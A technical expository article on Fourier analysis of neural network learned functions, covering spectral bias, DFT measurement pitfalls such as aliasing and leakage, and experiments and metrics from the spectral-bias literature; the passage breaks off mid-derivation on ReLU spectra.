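# Fourier analysis of the functions that neural networks learn

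## What does it mean for a network's function to have a frequency?

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations, and outputs one or more numbers, such as a score for the class "dog". Training changes this function by adjusting the weights. If the weights are fixed at any point, the network computes a single map $f$ from inputs to outputs, called the learned function. One can plot, differentiate or integrate $f$ without knowing anything about the layers that compute it.

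Fourier analysis expresses a function as a sum of waves. Engineers use it to analyze sounds and radio signals, which are functions of time. A neural network's function $f$ depends on its input, so its waves vary across the space of possible inputs instead of over time. A slow wave is a part of the output that hardly changes unless the input changes a lot, and a fast wave is a part that rises and falls many times over a small change in the input.

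### Waves in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. A wave has the form $A\sin(2\pi kx+\varphi)$. The frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles per unit of $x$, the amplitude $A$ is the height of the crests above the middle line, and the phase $\varphi$ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. Any reasonably well-behaved $f$ on this interval is a constant plus a sum of such waves with whole-number frequencies. The usual notation packs amplitude and phase into one complex number per frequency:

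$$f(x)=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}c_k\,e^{2\pi ikx},\qquad c_k=\int_0^1 f(x)\,e^{-2\pi ikx}\,dx.$$

The integral averages the product of $f$ and a wave of frequency $k$. Components of $f$ at other frequencies average to zero, so the Fourier coefficient $c_k$ measures only the component at frequency $k$. Its absolute value gives the size of the wave and its angle gives the phase. If $f$ is real-valued, a wave of amplitude $A$ appears as two coefficients of size $A/2$, one at $k$ and one at $-k$. The sizes $|c_k|$, ordered by frequency, form the spectrum of $f$. When $x$ runs over the whole number line, the frequencies form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum, and the coefficients become a function $\hat f(k)$, the Fourier transform.

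Parseval's theorem is what makes a spectrum easy to read. The mean square of a function equals the sum of the squared sizes of its coefficients:

$$\int_0^1|f(x)|^2\,dx=\sum_k|c_k|^2.$$

There are no cross terms, because the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero. The coefficient $c_0$ is the mean of $f$, so the sum over all the other frequencies is the variance. Each of these frequencies therefore accounts for a share of the variance, and the shares add up to 100%.

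Between $x=0$ and $x=1$, the graph of $f(x)=3\sin(2\pi\cdot 2x)+0.5\sin(2\pi\cdot 9x)$ has two big swells with a fine ripple on top. A sine wave of amplitude $A$ has variance $A^2/2$, so the frequency-2 term contributes 4.5 and the frequency-9 term contributes 0.125. The first term has only six times the amplitude of the second but 36 times the variance, so about 97% of the function's variance lies at frequency 2.

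The ripple contributes more to the function's slope than to its variance. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by $2\pi k$, so the swell's steepest slope is about 38 and the ripple's is about 28. The ripple has only 3% of the variance but accounts for 36% of the mean squared slope. A function with nearly all its variance at low frequency can therefore still react quite sharply to small changes in its input. The variance here is calculated over inputs spread evenly across the interval. In a real dataset, inputs cluster in some places and are missing from others, so the variance over the dataset can be divided differently among frequencies.

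Parseval's theorem also applies to the error between the network's output $h$ and the target function $f$, which supplies the training labels. The mean squared difference between them equals the sum over $k$ of $|\hat h(k)-\hat f(k)|^2$. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to split the training loss into a separate loss for each frequency, so one can measure how well the network has fitted each frequency. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, has no such simple decomposition, but one can still compare the spectra of $h$ and $f$.

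### Frequency vectors

With $d$ inputs instead of one, a wave has the form $\sin(2\pi\,\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x+\varphi)$, where $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x=k_1x_1+\dots+k_dx_d$. The frequency is now a vector $\mathbf k$. The wave oscillates along the direction of $\mathbf k$, and the length $|\mathbf k|$ is the number of cycles per unit of distance in that direction. The wave's value stays constant at right angles to $\mathbf k$, just as the height of a sheet of corrugated iron stays constant along a ridge.

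How fast a wave oscillates along a line depends on the line's direction. For example, a two-dimensional wave with frequency vector $\mathbf k=(3,4)$ goes through 3 cycles per unit when only the first input changes and 4 when only the second changes. It goes through 5, the maximum, in the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and stays constant in the direction $(-0.8,\,0.6)$.

Parseval's theorem carries over, with a sum or integral over all frequency vectors, and a low-frequency function is one whose variance lies mostly at short vectors. (For image-sized inputs the number of vectors is far too large for anyone to compute them all.)

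Papers use different units for frequency. The theory in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) is written with waves $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$, where $\mathbf k$ is in radians per unit of input, but the targets in its first experiments are defined with $\sin(2\pi kz+\varphi)$, where $k$ is in cycles per unit of input. The two units differ by a factor of $2\pi$. This changes no conclusion, but it can make numbers from two papers look comparable when they are not.

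### Function frequency and image frequency

Images have a second kind of frequency, which is easily confused with the frequency of the network's function. A greyscale image is itself a function from position on a two-dimensional grid to brightness, so it has its own spectrum. An image of a blank wall has only frequency zero, while a sharp edge or a fine weave adds high frequencies. Image frequency is a property of the input and doesn't depend on the network that processes it.

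Xu and colleagues distinguish image frequency from response frequency, which is how fast the network's output oscillates as the whole image moves through the space of images. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) calls this function frequency. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, an image frequency is a pair of numbers, while a function frequency is a vector of 784 numbers, one per pixel. The vector's $j$-th entry is the rate at which the output oscillates when only pixel $j$ gets brighter.

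A linear score with a checkerboard for weights separates the two cleanly. Give each of the 784 pixels a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, alternating like the squares of a chessboard, and let the score be the weighted sum

$$f(\mathbf x)=\sum_{i,j}(-1)^{i+j}x_{ij}.$$

Viewed as an image, the weights have the highest frequency that a pixel grid can hold, because they alternate from each pixel to the next. But $f$ is linear, so if the checkerboard is blended gradually into a plain grey image, the score rises by the same amount at each step. Along any other straight line through image space, the score also changes at a constant rate or stays the same. Only a constant function varies more slowly. Because a non-constant linear function grows without bound, it has a Fourier transform only in a generalised sense, in which its whole spectrum is at frequency zero. Rahaman and colleagues need the same generalisation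 for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For the opposite case, let $b(\mathbf x)$ be the average brightness of the image and let $g(\mathbf x)=\sin(2\pi\cdot 50\,b(\mathbf x))$. This score depends only on image frequency zero and is unaffected by any detail in the picture, yet it goes through fifty full cycles as the image brightens from all black to all white.

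The two notions are connected because a frequency vector over image space has one entry per pixel, so we can display it as an image. The pattern in that image has an image frequency, and the length of the vector is the function frequency. For $g$, the pattern is a uniform grey, with every entry equal to $50/784$. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues construct waves $\sin(2\pi f\langle\mathbf X,\mathbf F\rangle)$ over images $\mathbf X$, where $\mathbf F$ is a striped pattern of unit length and $\langle\mathbf X,\mathbf F\rangle$ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products. They can change the fineness of the stripes and the rate $f$ independently.

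Function frequency and image frequency coincide when a network memorises a single picture by taking in the two coordinates of a pixel and putting out its brightness, because the function it learns is then the image itself. *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2022) includes an example in which a coarse version of a photograph appears before the details. This example probably adds to the confusion between the two kinds of frequency, because it suggests that a classifier must also learn from blurry features before sharp ones. That claim is about image frequency and needs its own evidence.

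The mix-up affects measurements of simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures how simple a function a CLIP model computes (CLIP is an OpenAI system that scores how well an image matches a caption). The paper varies an image's low and high frequencies separately, records how much the scores change, and uses the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity as its measure of simplicity. On that measure the checkerboard score gets zero, the lowest possible value, even though it is linear, while the fifty-cycle function of brightness gets an infinite value.

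The ratio may still track something real in models trained on photographs. When Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation functions of one fine-tuned CLIP model in steps, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure that ignores image frequency stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. The rise was less regular for a larger model. But the ratio measures a preference among image frequencies, and connecting that preference to the simplicity of the function requires a further argument.

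A paper's title doesn't reliably show whether the Fourier transform is applied to the learned function. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) transform only the input images. They find that a classifier uses the amplitudes of an image's waves before it uses their phases. Similarly, the filters of a convolutional network reshape the spectrum of the image rather than that of the model function, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods*.

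### Where the approach came from, and what people want from it

Mathematicians brought Fourier analysis to neural networks well before deep learning took off. In 1993 Andrew Barron bounded how well a network with one hidden layer can approximate a function $f$, using the quantity

$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega,$$

which weights every wave in $f$ by its frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a "Fourier-side Lipschitz-type complexity", that is, a relative of the largest slope. Work of this kind concerns what some network could represent. It leaves open which function training actually arrives at.

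Two groups took up that question independently in 2018. One was Rahaman, Baratin and their co-authors in Montreal and Heidelberg. The other was Xu, Zhang and Xiao, who first submitted their paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, on 3 July 2018. Each group acknowledges the other's result as simultaneous.

Both papers were motivated by the puzzle that networks with far more parameters than training examples could fit almost anything, including random labels, yet tended to do well on new data. Xu and colleagues write in their overview that even an MNIST classifier, which has 784 inputs, was impossible to visualise, so they trained networks on curves with one input and plotted the results. They add that without those plots, it would have been hard even to think of Fourier transforms for networks on real datasets. Both groups reported that networks tend to fit the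 low-frequency parts of a target function before the high-frequency parts during training. Rahaman's group named this spectral bias, and Xu's group named it the frequency principle.

A function's spectrum might serve as a measure of its complexity, as Belis and colleagues recently argued. For functions of continuous inputs, the argument links the spectrum to smoothness. Integrating by parts $m$ times shows that the Fourier coefficient of $f$ at frequency $k$ equals that of its $m$-th derivative, divided by $(2\pi ik)^m$. If that derivative has a finite integral in absolute value (and $f$ dies away at infinity), the coefficient is at most a constant times $1/|k|^m$. The more times $f$ can be differentiated in this way, the faster its spectrum must fall. Belis and colleagues grant that using smoothness as the measure of simplicity for a given task rests on assumptions about the data.

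Frequency is linked to generalisation through how a network behaves between training points. A finite sample determines a function only up to some frequency. Above that frequency, a large network could oscillate in countless ways and still pass through every point. Xu and colleagues argue that training keeps these higher-frequency components small, so the network predicts well if the target also has little high-frequency content and badly if it has a lot. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) calls the effect a "partial explanation" of why deep networks generalise.

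Both works support the step to real data by noting that natural signals have most of their power at low frequencies. This is relevant to a network that memorises a picture from coordinates, but not to a classifier, because a photograph can be smooth while its label changes abruptly as the image changes. The relevant spectrum for a classifier is that of the label as a function of the image. The check by Xu and colleagues in 2019 is therefore stronger evidence, because they transformed the labels of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, along selected directions in image space and found that low frequencies dominated.

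People also hope to use a network's frequencies to tell how sensitive it is to small changes in its input. Rahaman and colleagues propose using the Fourier transform this way, and Xu and colleagues connect high function frequencies with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The ripple in the worked example shows how high frequencies can make a function sensitive. But slope depends on amplitude as well as frequency. The checkerboard score doesn't oscillate at all, yet shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, too little for anyone to notice, moves the score by 7.84. So a low-frequency spectrum does not guarantee robustness. Researchers also disagree about whether robust networks should be simple. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite some papers that derive robustness guarantees from smoothness and others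 that argue a robust model has to be more complex than an ordinary one.

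## How is the spectrum computed when the input has one or two dimensions?

For a network with a single input, an ordinary laptop can compute the spectrum in well under a second. A program can evaluate the network at only finitely many inputs, so it replaces the integral in the Fourier coefficient with a sum over sample points, called the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). This introduces two errors, aliasing and spectral leakage, and both can make the spectrum include waves that aren't in the network's function.

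### The procedure

Let $h$ be the network and $f$ the target, and suppose the experimenter made up $f$ and so knows its value everywhere.

1. Choose an interval of inputs, for example from 0 to 1. The DFT covers only waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the interval, so a longer interval gives more closely spaced frequencies.
2. Evaluate the network at $N$ equally spaced points $x_n=n/N$, with $n$ running from 0 to $N-1$.
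3. For each whole number $k$, compute
$$H_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}h(x_n)\,e^{-2\pi ikn/N}.$$
4. Read off the amplitudes. The coefficients at $k$ and $-k$ each hold half of a wave's amplitude, so the amplitude is $2|H_k|$.
5. Compute the coefficients $F_k$ of the target on the same grid, and compare the two spectra frequency by frequency.

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes all $N$ coefficients in about $N\log N$ operations by reusing intermediate sums. With 200 points, the earlier example $3\sin(2\pi\cdot 2x)+0.5\sin(2\pi\cdot 9x)$ gives amplitudes of 3 and 0.5 at frequencies 2 and 9, and zero elsewhere apart from rounding error. Repeating this computation every hundred steps or so shows how the network's spectrum changes during training.

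The grid in step 2 deliberately omits $x=1$. If 200 evenly spaced points include both 0 and 1, a wave of frequency 50 completes 50.25 cycles in the DFT's window, and its measured amplitude is about 10% too low. At frequency 5 the error is only 0.1%. A perfect fit would therefore look slightly worse at high frequencies, which is the effect people are trying to measure. Dividing by the target's DFT on the same grid removes this error, but dividing by the amplitude used to define the target does not.

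Papers differ in how they carry out step 5. Rahaman and colleagues divide the network's amplitude by the target's, so a wave scores 0 when it is absent from the output and 1 when it has reached full height. This ratio ignores phase. Xu and colleagues use the relative error

$$\Delta(k)=\frac{|H_k-F_k|}{|F_k|},$$

which is 1 if the output contains nothing at frequency $k$ and 0 if amplitude and phase are both right. Take a wave of full height that sits a sixth of a cycle away from where it should be. Its amplitude ratio is 1, a perfect score, and its relative error is also 1, the same as if the wave were missing.

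Dividing the error by the target's amplitude works well when all the target's waves have similar sizes, but it can mislead when the target's spectrum falls steeply. Suppose the target's amplitude at frequency $k$ is $1/k^2$ and the error has amplitude 0.001 at every frequency. The relative error is then 0.1% at frequency 1, 10% at frequency 10 and 90% at frequency 30. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) describes this effect in models that learn to solve Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics. There, a spectral bias can appear at high frequencies even though the model learns all frequencies at the same rate.

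*CFNN* (2026), which proposes a network based on continued fractions, recommends the division for nearly the opposite reason. It divides the power of the error by the power of the target so that the target's natural decay does not distort the comparison. Both positions are reasonable. An absolute error makes the high frequencies of such a target look well fitted because they have little power, while a relative error makes them look badly fitted because the divisor is tiny. It's probably safest to plot both errors, or to choose a target whose waves all have the same amplitude.

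### Aliasing

On a grid of 200 points over $[0,1]$, a wave of frequency 190 looks like a wave of frequency 10. At the grid point $x_n=n/200$,

$$\sin\left(2\pi\cdot190\cdot\tfrac{n}{200}\right)=\sin\left(2\pi n-2\pi\cdot10\cdot\tfrac{n}{200}\right)=-\sin\left(2\pi\cdot10\cdot\tfrac{n}{200}\right),$$

because $2\pi n$ is a whole number of turns. From one grid point to the next the fast wave advances by 0.95 of a cycle, and this leaves it in the same position as a step back by 0.05. The wheels of a wagon seem to turn backwards in old films for the same reason.

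In general, the DFT adds up all the true coefficients whose frequencies differ by a multiple of $N$:

$$H_k=\sum_{m=-\infty}^{\infty}c_{k+mN}.$$

With 200 points, the computed coefficient at frequency 10 therefore includes the true coefficients at 210, $-190$, 410 and so on. Only frequencies below $N/2$, here 100, have their own computed coefficients. *Semiparametric estimation of spectral density function for irregular spatial data* (2015) gives the same rule for the power spectrum of random spatial data, where the powers add. For a single function, the coefficients add with their phases, so those from other frequencies can cancel the true coefficient as well as increase it.

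A finer grid reduces aliasing and only requires evaluating the network at more points. It never removes aliasing completely from a ReLU network. With one input, such a network is piecewise linear, and the Fourier coefficients of a function with corners shrink like $1/k^2$ without reaching zero. Doubling the number of points $N$ therefore cuts the aliasing error to roughly a quarter. To check whether the grid is fine enough, one can double $N$ and see whether the amplitudes of interest change.

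Aliasing can also occur in the training data, and a finer evaluation grid does not remove it. Xu and colleagues point out that if the target has strong high frequencies and there are too few training points, the labels contain artificial low frequencies. According to their frequency principle, the network then fits these low frequencies first.

### Spectral leakage

The DFT of $N$ samples describes a repeating function, in which the first sample follows the last. If the values at the two ends of the interval differ, the function jumps where one repetition meets the next. This jump adds false content at every frequency, an effect called spectral leakage.

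For the ramp $f(x)=x$ on $[0,1)$, integration by parts gives

$$c_k=\int_0^1x\,e^{-2\pi ikx}\,dx=\frac{i}{2\pi k},\qquad |c_k|=\frac{1}{2\pi k}\quad(k\geq1).$$

Although the ramp is a straight line, its spectrum has no highest frequency. Frequency 1 accounts for 61% of the ramp's variance, and the frequencies above 10 together account for almost 6%. A finer grid doesn't remove these high frequencies, because the DFT magnitudes approach $1/(2\pi k)$ as $N$ grows.

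A pure wave also leaks into other frequencies if the interval ends partway through a cycle. A wave of frequency 5.5 on $[0,1]$ appears mainly as two waves at frequencies 5 and 6, each with roughly two thirds of its amplitude, and about a fifth of its variance spreads over all the other frequencies.

One remedy is to remove the trend by subtracting the straight line that joins the two end values, then transform the remainder and report the line separately. For the ramp, the remainder is zero. For $x^2$, the remainder has equal values at the two ends but different slopes, so the false coefficients fall like $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$.

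Another is windowing, multiplying the samples by a smooth bump that drops to zero at both ends. With the Hann window $\sin^2(\pi x)$, the ramp's coefficients from frequency 2 upward shrink to $1/(4\pi k(k^2-1))$, which makes the one at frequency 50 about 5,000 times smaller than before. The drawbacks are that each true wave spreads onto the two neighbouring frequencies and that inputs near the ends have little effect on the result.

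Leakage is a minor error if the spectrum changes slowly with frequency and can be a bigger one if it changes rapidly, according to *The bias-variance trade-off in Thomson's multitaper estimator* (2015), which analyses a method that averages the spectra from several windows. The spectrum of a sum of a few sines, the most common target in this field, changes rapidly because it consists of isolated peaks. Experimenters usually avoid leakage by giving every sine a whole number of cycles. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, avoids it more thoroughly by using inputs on a circle, which has no ends.

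### Experiments with sums of sines

Rahaman and colleagues built the best-known target of this kind for their Experiment 1. It is a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, each with a random phase, sampled at 200 equally spaced points over $[0,1]$. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units for 80,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Every step used all 200 points to avoid noise from random batches. Every 100 steps they computed the DFT and recorded the amplitude ratio at each of the ten frequencies. They averaged the results over ten runs, each with new phases.

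In one setting all ten waves had amplitude 1, and in the other the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first in both. The setting with rising amplitudes is the more convincing test, because the frequency-50 wave contributes 100 times as much to the initial squared error as the frequency-5 wave. If training removed the largest errors first, the network would have fitted the high frequencies first.

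Leakage could slightly distort the early measurements, because a partly trained network may have different values at the two ends of the interval, even though the target doesn't. A difference of 1 can add as much as 0.064 to the amplitude at frequency 5. That is small for a wave of amplitude 1, but in the rising setting the wave's amplitude is only 0.1, so it could look more than half learned when the network has only learned a slope. From frequency 20 upward, the same difference changes the ratio by at most 4%, so leakage can't explain the order in which the network learns those waves.

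A more serious limitation is that Rahaman and colleagues computed the spectrum on the same 200 points they trained on. The function $\sin(2\pi\cdot190x)+\sin(2\pi\cdot10x)$ is zero at all of those points, by the aliasing identity above, but its magnitude reaches nearly 2 between them. Adding any multiple of it to the network's output would change neither the training loss nor any measurement in the experiment.

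So the experiment shows the order in which the network fits the frequencies in its training labels. The training grid is ideal for this, since the squared sizes of $H_k-F_k$ add up exactly to the training error. The experiment doesn't show whether the learned function is also smooth between the training points, and using spectral bias to answer that question would be circular. Evaluating the trained network at 2,000 points would extend the measured spectrum to frequency 1,000.

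People who fit networks to sound recordings have a practical reason to check the output between the training points. In *Learnable Spectral Activations*, Shor, Litany and Bronstein (2026) work with networks that take time as input and output the height of the sound wave. Many such networks first turn the time into a set of sines and cosines. Shor and colleagues warn that including higher frequencies helps to fit fine detail but also raises the risk of aliasing off the training grid. They therefore treat the fit on the grid and the behaviour between its points as separate results.

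*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (2024) repeats Experiment 1 on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which have an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. It uses the same target, 200 points and amplitude ratio. Ordinary ReLU networks again fitted the higher frequencies poorly, even when they were very deep and wide and trained for 80,000 steps. Sufficiently large KANs fitted nearly all ten frequencies at the same time, within 8,000 steps. This is evidence that the measure itself doesn't force low frequencies to appear before high ones. In a separate test on random functions, the KANs overfitted more easily, which the paper attributes to their lack of spectral bias.

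Xu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a quite different network, which had a single hidden layer of 8,000 units with smooth tanh activations. The target was $\sin x+\sin3x+\sin5x$ at 201 equally spaced points from $-3.14$ to $3.14$. They tracked the relative error at the three peaks of the spectrum. It fell very fast at the lowest frequency, much more slowly at the middle one, and last at the highest. All three waves have the same amplitude, so dividing by the target's amplitude doesn't inflate the error at higher frequencies. The relative error is also sensitive to phase, so the result doesn't depend on Rahaman's less strict ratio. This experiment also computed the spectrum on the training grid. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order on another one-dimensional target, again using the relative error.

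In their Experiment 2, Rahaman and colleagues tested how well each learned frequency survives random changes to the weights. They trained the same kind of network on frequencies 10 to 50 with equal amplitudes, then moved all its weights by a distance $\delta$ in a random direction and recomputed the DFT. They averaged the results over 100 directions and divided by the amplitudes before the move. The high frequencies lost far more of their amplitude than the low ones. They conclude that the weights must be finely tuned together to express high frequencies, and that such settings fill only a small volume of weight space.

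Simple geometry may explain part of this fragility. If a change of weights shifts some stretches of the curve sideways by 0.01, a wave of frequency 10 moves by a tenth of a cycle there, while a wave of frequency 50 moves by half a cycle, which turns it upside down. Shifts that vary along the curve will therefore wipe out fast waves and leave slow ones nearly intact. The fragility would then be at least as much a property of fast waves as of networks.

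### Networks that draw pictures

For a network that maps pixel coordinates to colour, the procedure carries over with a double sum. One evaluates the network on a grid of $N$ by $M$ pixels and computes, for each colour channel $a$,

$$\mathcal F_{u,v}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}a_{n,m}\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{un}{N}+\frac{vm}{M}\right)}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles along the two sides of the picture. Aliasing limits the measurable frequencies along each side separately, and leakage occurs wherever opposite edges differ. A photograph with bright sky at the top and dark grass at the bottom has a jump where those edges meet when the picture repeats, which produces a false streak along the spectrum's vertical-frequency axis.

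A two-dimensional spectrum is hard to compare across networks, so most papers reduce it to a curve. In *Spectral Energy Centroid*, Dadela, Kania and colleagues (2026) group the frequency vectors into rings by their length, rounded down, and add up $|\mathcal F_{u,v}|^2$ over each ring and over the colour channels. The vector $(3,4)$ has length 5, so it goes into ring 5. Outer rings contain more vectors, about $2\pi r$ of them at radius $r$, so the ring totals rise with frequency even for pure noise, which has equal power at every vector. A reader therefore has to check whether a plot shows totals or averages.

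Dadela and colleagues then reduce the curve to one number, the mean radius weighted by energy, leaving out the constant part:

$$\text{SEC}=\frac{\sum_r r\,\mathcal E(r)}{\sum_r\mathcal E(r)},$$

where $\mathcal E(r)$ is the total for ring $r$. The one-dimensional version of this number for $3\sin(2\pi\cdot 2x)+0.5\sin(2\pi\cdot 9x)$ is 2.2, which gives little hint of the ripple at frequency 9. And as Dadela and colleagues acknowledge, very different spectra can share a centroid. A picture with half its energy in ring 1 and half in ring 9 gets the same 5 as a picture with everything in ring 5.

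The centroid is still a good guide to how hard a picture is to learn. On 100 photographs, with four types of network in three sizes, the rank correlation between a photograph's centroid and the accuracy of the network's copy was between $-0.70$ and $-0.87$. Dadela and colleagues also used the centroid to choose the range of a network's input frequencies. They searched exhaustively for the best setting for each of ten photographs, then gave each of the other 90 the setting of the photograph with the closest centroid. For the largest network with fixed sines and cosines at its input, this raised the average accuracy from 29.0 to 31.7 decibels. Searching exhaustively on the 90 photographs themselves gave 32.1 decibels.

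The computation is still manageable with three inputs, but not with many more. At 200 points per input, one input takes 200 evaluations, two take 40,000 and three take 8 million. The 784 inputs of an MNIST classifier would take $200^{784}$ evaluations.

### A single number for spectral bias

A heat map of ten frequencies over 80,000 steps can show a bias without measuring its size. *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias* (Kiessling and Thor, 2022) defines a numerical measure that starts from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the variance of the residual $r=f-h$ divided by the variance of the target. An FVU of 0 means a perfect fit, up to a constant offset.

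The variance here is over the data, so inputs count in proportion to how often they occur. To carry this into the Fourier transform, Kiessling and Thor multiply the residual, minus its mean, by the square root of the data density $p$. The squared size of the product $r_p$ then integrates to the variance of the residual, and Parseval's theorem splits that variance by frequency. A cutoff $\omega_0$ divides the frequencies into low and high, which gives $\text{FVU}=E_{\text{low}}+E_{\text{high}}$, and the spectral bias is

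$$SB=\frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}}.$$

It runs from $-1$ to 1. At 0 the error splits evenly between low and high frequencies, and at 0.8 the high frequencies account for 90% of it.

The cutoff is the frequency at or below which half of the target's variance lies. This makes scores comparable between targets, but "high" then has no fixed meaning. In Rahaman's target with equal amplitudes, the five lowest of the ten frequencies make up half the variance, so everything above 25 is high. With rising amplitudes, the closest split falls at 40, and a wave of frequency 30 changes from high to low. The main alternative, used in *CFNN*, sets the cutoff at a quarter of the maximum frequency. Its weakness is that the maximum frequency of a sampled signal depends on the spacing of the points, so halving the spacing doubles the cutoff.

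The $SB$ score can't be interpreted without the FVU. A network that outputs the same number everywhere has learned nothing, and its residual is the target itself, up to a constant. The halving rule then makes the two errors equal, so $SB=0$, the same score as a network that learns low and high frequencies equally well. A network with an FVU of 0.001 and an $SB$ of 0.7 is clearly biased on this measure, yet it has captured 99.8% of the target's high-frequency variance.

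Kiessling and Thor give two ways to compute the score. Method 1 is the grid procedure. It uses the FFT of the weighted target to find $\omega_0$, then takes the FFT of the weighted residual and sums its squared magnitudes below $\omega_0$. If the data follow a bell curve, the factor $\sqrt p$ falls to zero at both ends and acts as a window, so leakage is a minor concern. Uniform data, such as the pixels of an image, lack this window and are more exposed to leakage.

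Method 2 is for scattered samples. Keeping only the low frequencies of a function is the same as averaging it with a particular weighting, the sinc function $\sin(x)/x$. Kiessling and Thor estimate the integrals from random samples (the Monte Carlo method), which leads to a sum over all pairs of data points:

$$E_{\text{low}}\approx\frac{1}{N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}\sum_{i,j}\frac{r_p(x_i)\,r_p(x_j)}{p(x_i)\,p(x_j)}\left(\frac{\omega_0}{\pi}\right)^{d}\prod_{l=1}^{d}\mathrm{sinc}\left(\omega_0(x_i^l-x_j^l)\right).$$

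Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $x_i^l$ is the $l$-th input of data point $i$. Pairs of nearby points get a large positive weight. If the network's errors at neighbouring points have the same sign, their products are positive and the low-frequency error is large. If the errors keep changing sign from point to point, the products cancel and the low-frequency error is small.

This method needs neither a grid nor a Fourier transform, and the computing time for the sum grows only in proportion to $d$. But it takes about $N^2$ operations, and its random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. It also requires the density $p$. In one dimension an estimate from the data works well, and Kiessling and Thor found only a marginal difference from the true density. They warn that estimating a density is hard in general, and it is far harder for images than for one-dimensional data.

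Their main test target is $e^{-x^2/2}\,\mathrm{Si}(100x)$, where Si is the sine integral. It looks like a sharp step with fine ripples around it, and its spectrum extends to about 100 radians per unit of $x$. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 64 units on 4,096 points from a standard normal distribution. Method 1 used a separate grid of 16,384 points, and Method 2 used 4,096 fresh random points. Both could therefore detect errors between the training points, unlike the readings in Rahaman's experiment. The two methods agreed almost perfectly and gave an $SB$ of about 0.7 throughout training, which means 85% of the error was at high frequencies.

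Most of this target's variance comes from the step, and the cutoff for "high" frequencies works out to about 2.3 radians per unit, or one cycle every 2.7 units. Nearly all the data lie between $-2$ and 2, so any wave with more than about one and a half cycles across that range counts as high frequency. The score is also based on the error alone, so $SB$ would be positive even for a network that reproduced every fast wave in the target but added false ones. The full spectrum is needed to distinguish that network from one that missed the target's fast waves.

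For image regression, Kiessling and Thor trained a network with eight layers of 128 units on every other pixel of a photograph cropped to 512 by 512. The $SB$ climbed during training and stayed above 0.8 for most of it, while the output images sharpened somewhat but remained blurry. The FVU stayed at a few tenths, compared with well below 0.1 for the one-dimensional target. The image network was missing a large part of the detail and the one-dimensional network very little, even though their $SB$ scores are close.

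The same caution applies to Kiessling and Thor's comparison of depths. They trained networks of one, two, four and eight layers, each with 1,024 units in total, on the step-like target. Deeper networks had a higher $SB$ but a lower FVU. They interpret this to mean that deeper networks did better at high frequencies in absolute terms, but improved even more at low frequencies.

*Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness For Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Kammonen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used Method 1 on the same target to compare two algorithms for training the same network, which had one hidden layer of 1,024 cosine units. With stochastic gradient descent, the $SB$ stayed close to 1. The other algorithm draws the frequencies of the cosines at random, keeps the useful ones, and solves for their amplitudes directly. With this algorithm, the $SB$ fell to about 0. At least for this shallow network,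 then, the bias came from the training algorithm rather than from an inability to represent high frequencies.

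## What spectrum does the architecture favour before any training?

Part of a network's preference for low frequencies exists before training starts. The activation function fixes how fast the spectrum must fall at very high frequencies, and researchers can derive that rate exactly. The rate doesn't determine how much high-frequency content typical weights produce, so researchers measure that by drawing weights at random. The derivation and the measurements can lead to opposite conclusions about how strongly a network favours low frequencies.

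### One input

A ReLU network with a single input computes a curve of straight pieces joined at kinks. Its slope is a staircase, so its second derivative is zero except for a spike at each kink, as strong as the change of slope there. Differentiating twice multiplies the Fourier transform by $-k^2$, with $k$ in radians per unit of input throughout this section. A spike of strength $s_j$ at $x_j$ has the transform $s_je^{-ikx_j}$. For every $k$ other than zero, therefore,

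$$\hat f(k)=-\frac1{k^2}\sum_j s_j\,e^{-ikx_j}.$$

Each kink adds a wave of constant size, and the division by $k^2$ makes the total fall.

Take a triangular bump that is zero up to $-1$, rises to 1 at 0 and returns to zero at 1. Three ReLU units produce it, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The slope changes by 1, $-2$ and 1 at the three kinks, which gives

$$\hat f(k)=-\frac{e^{ik}-2+e^{-ik}}{k^2}=\frac{2-2\cos k}{k^2}.$$

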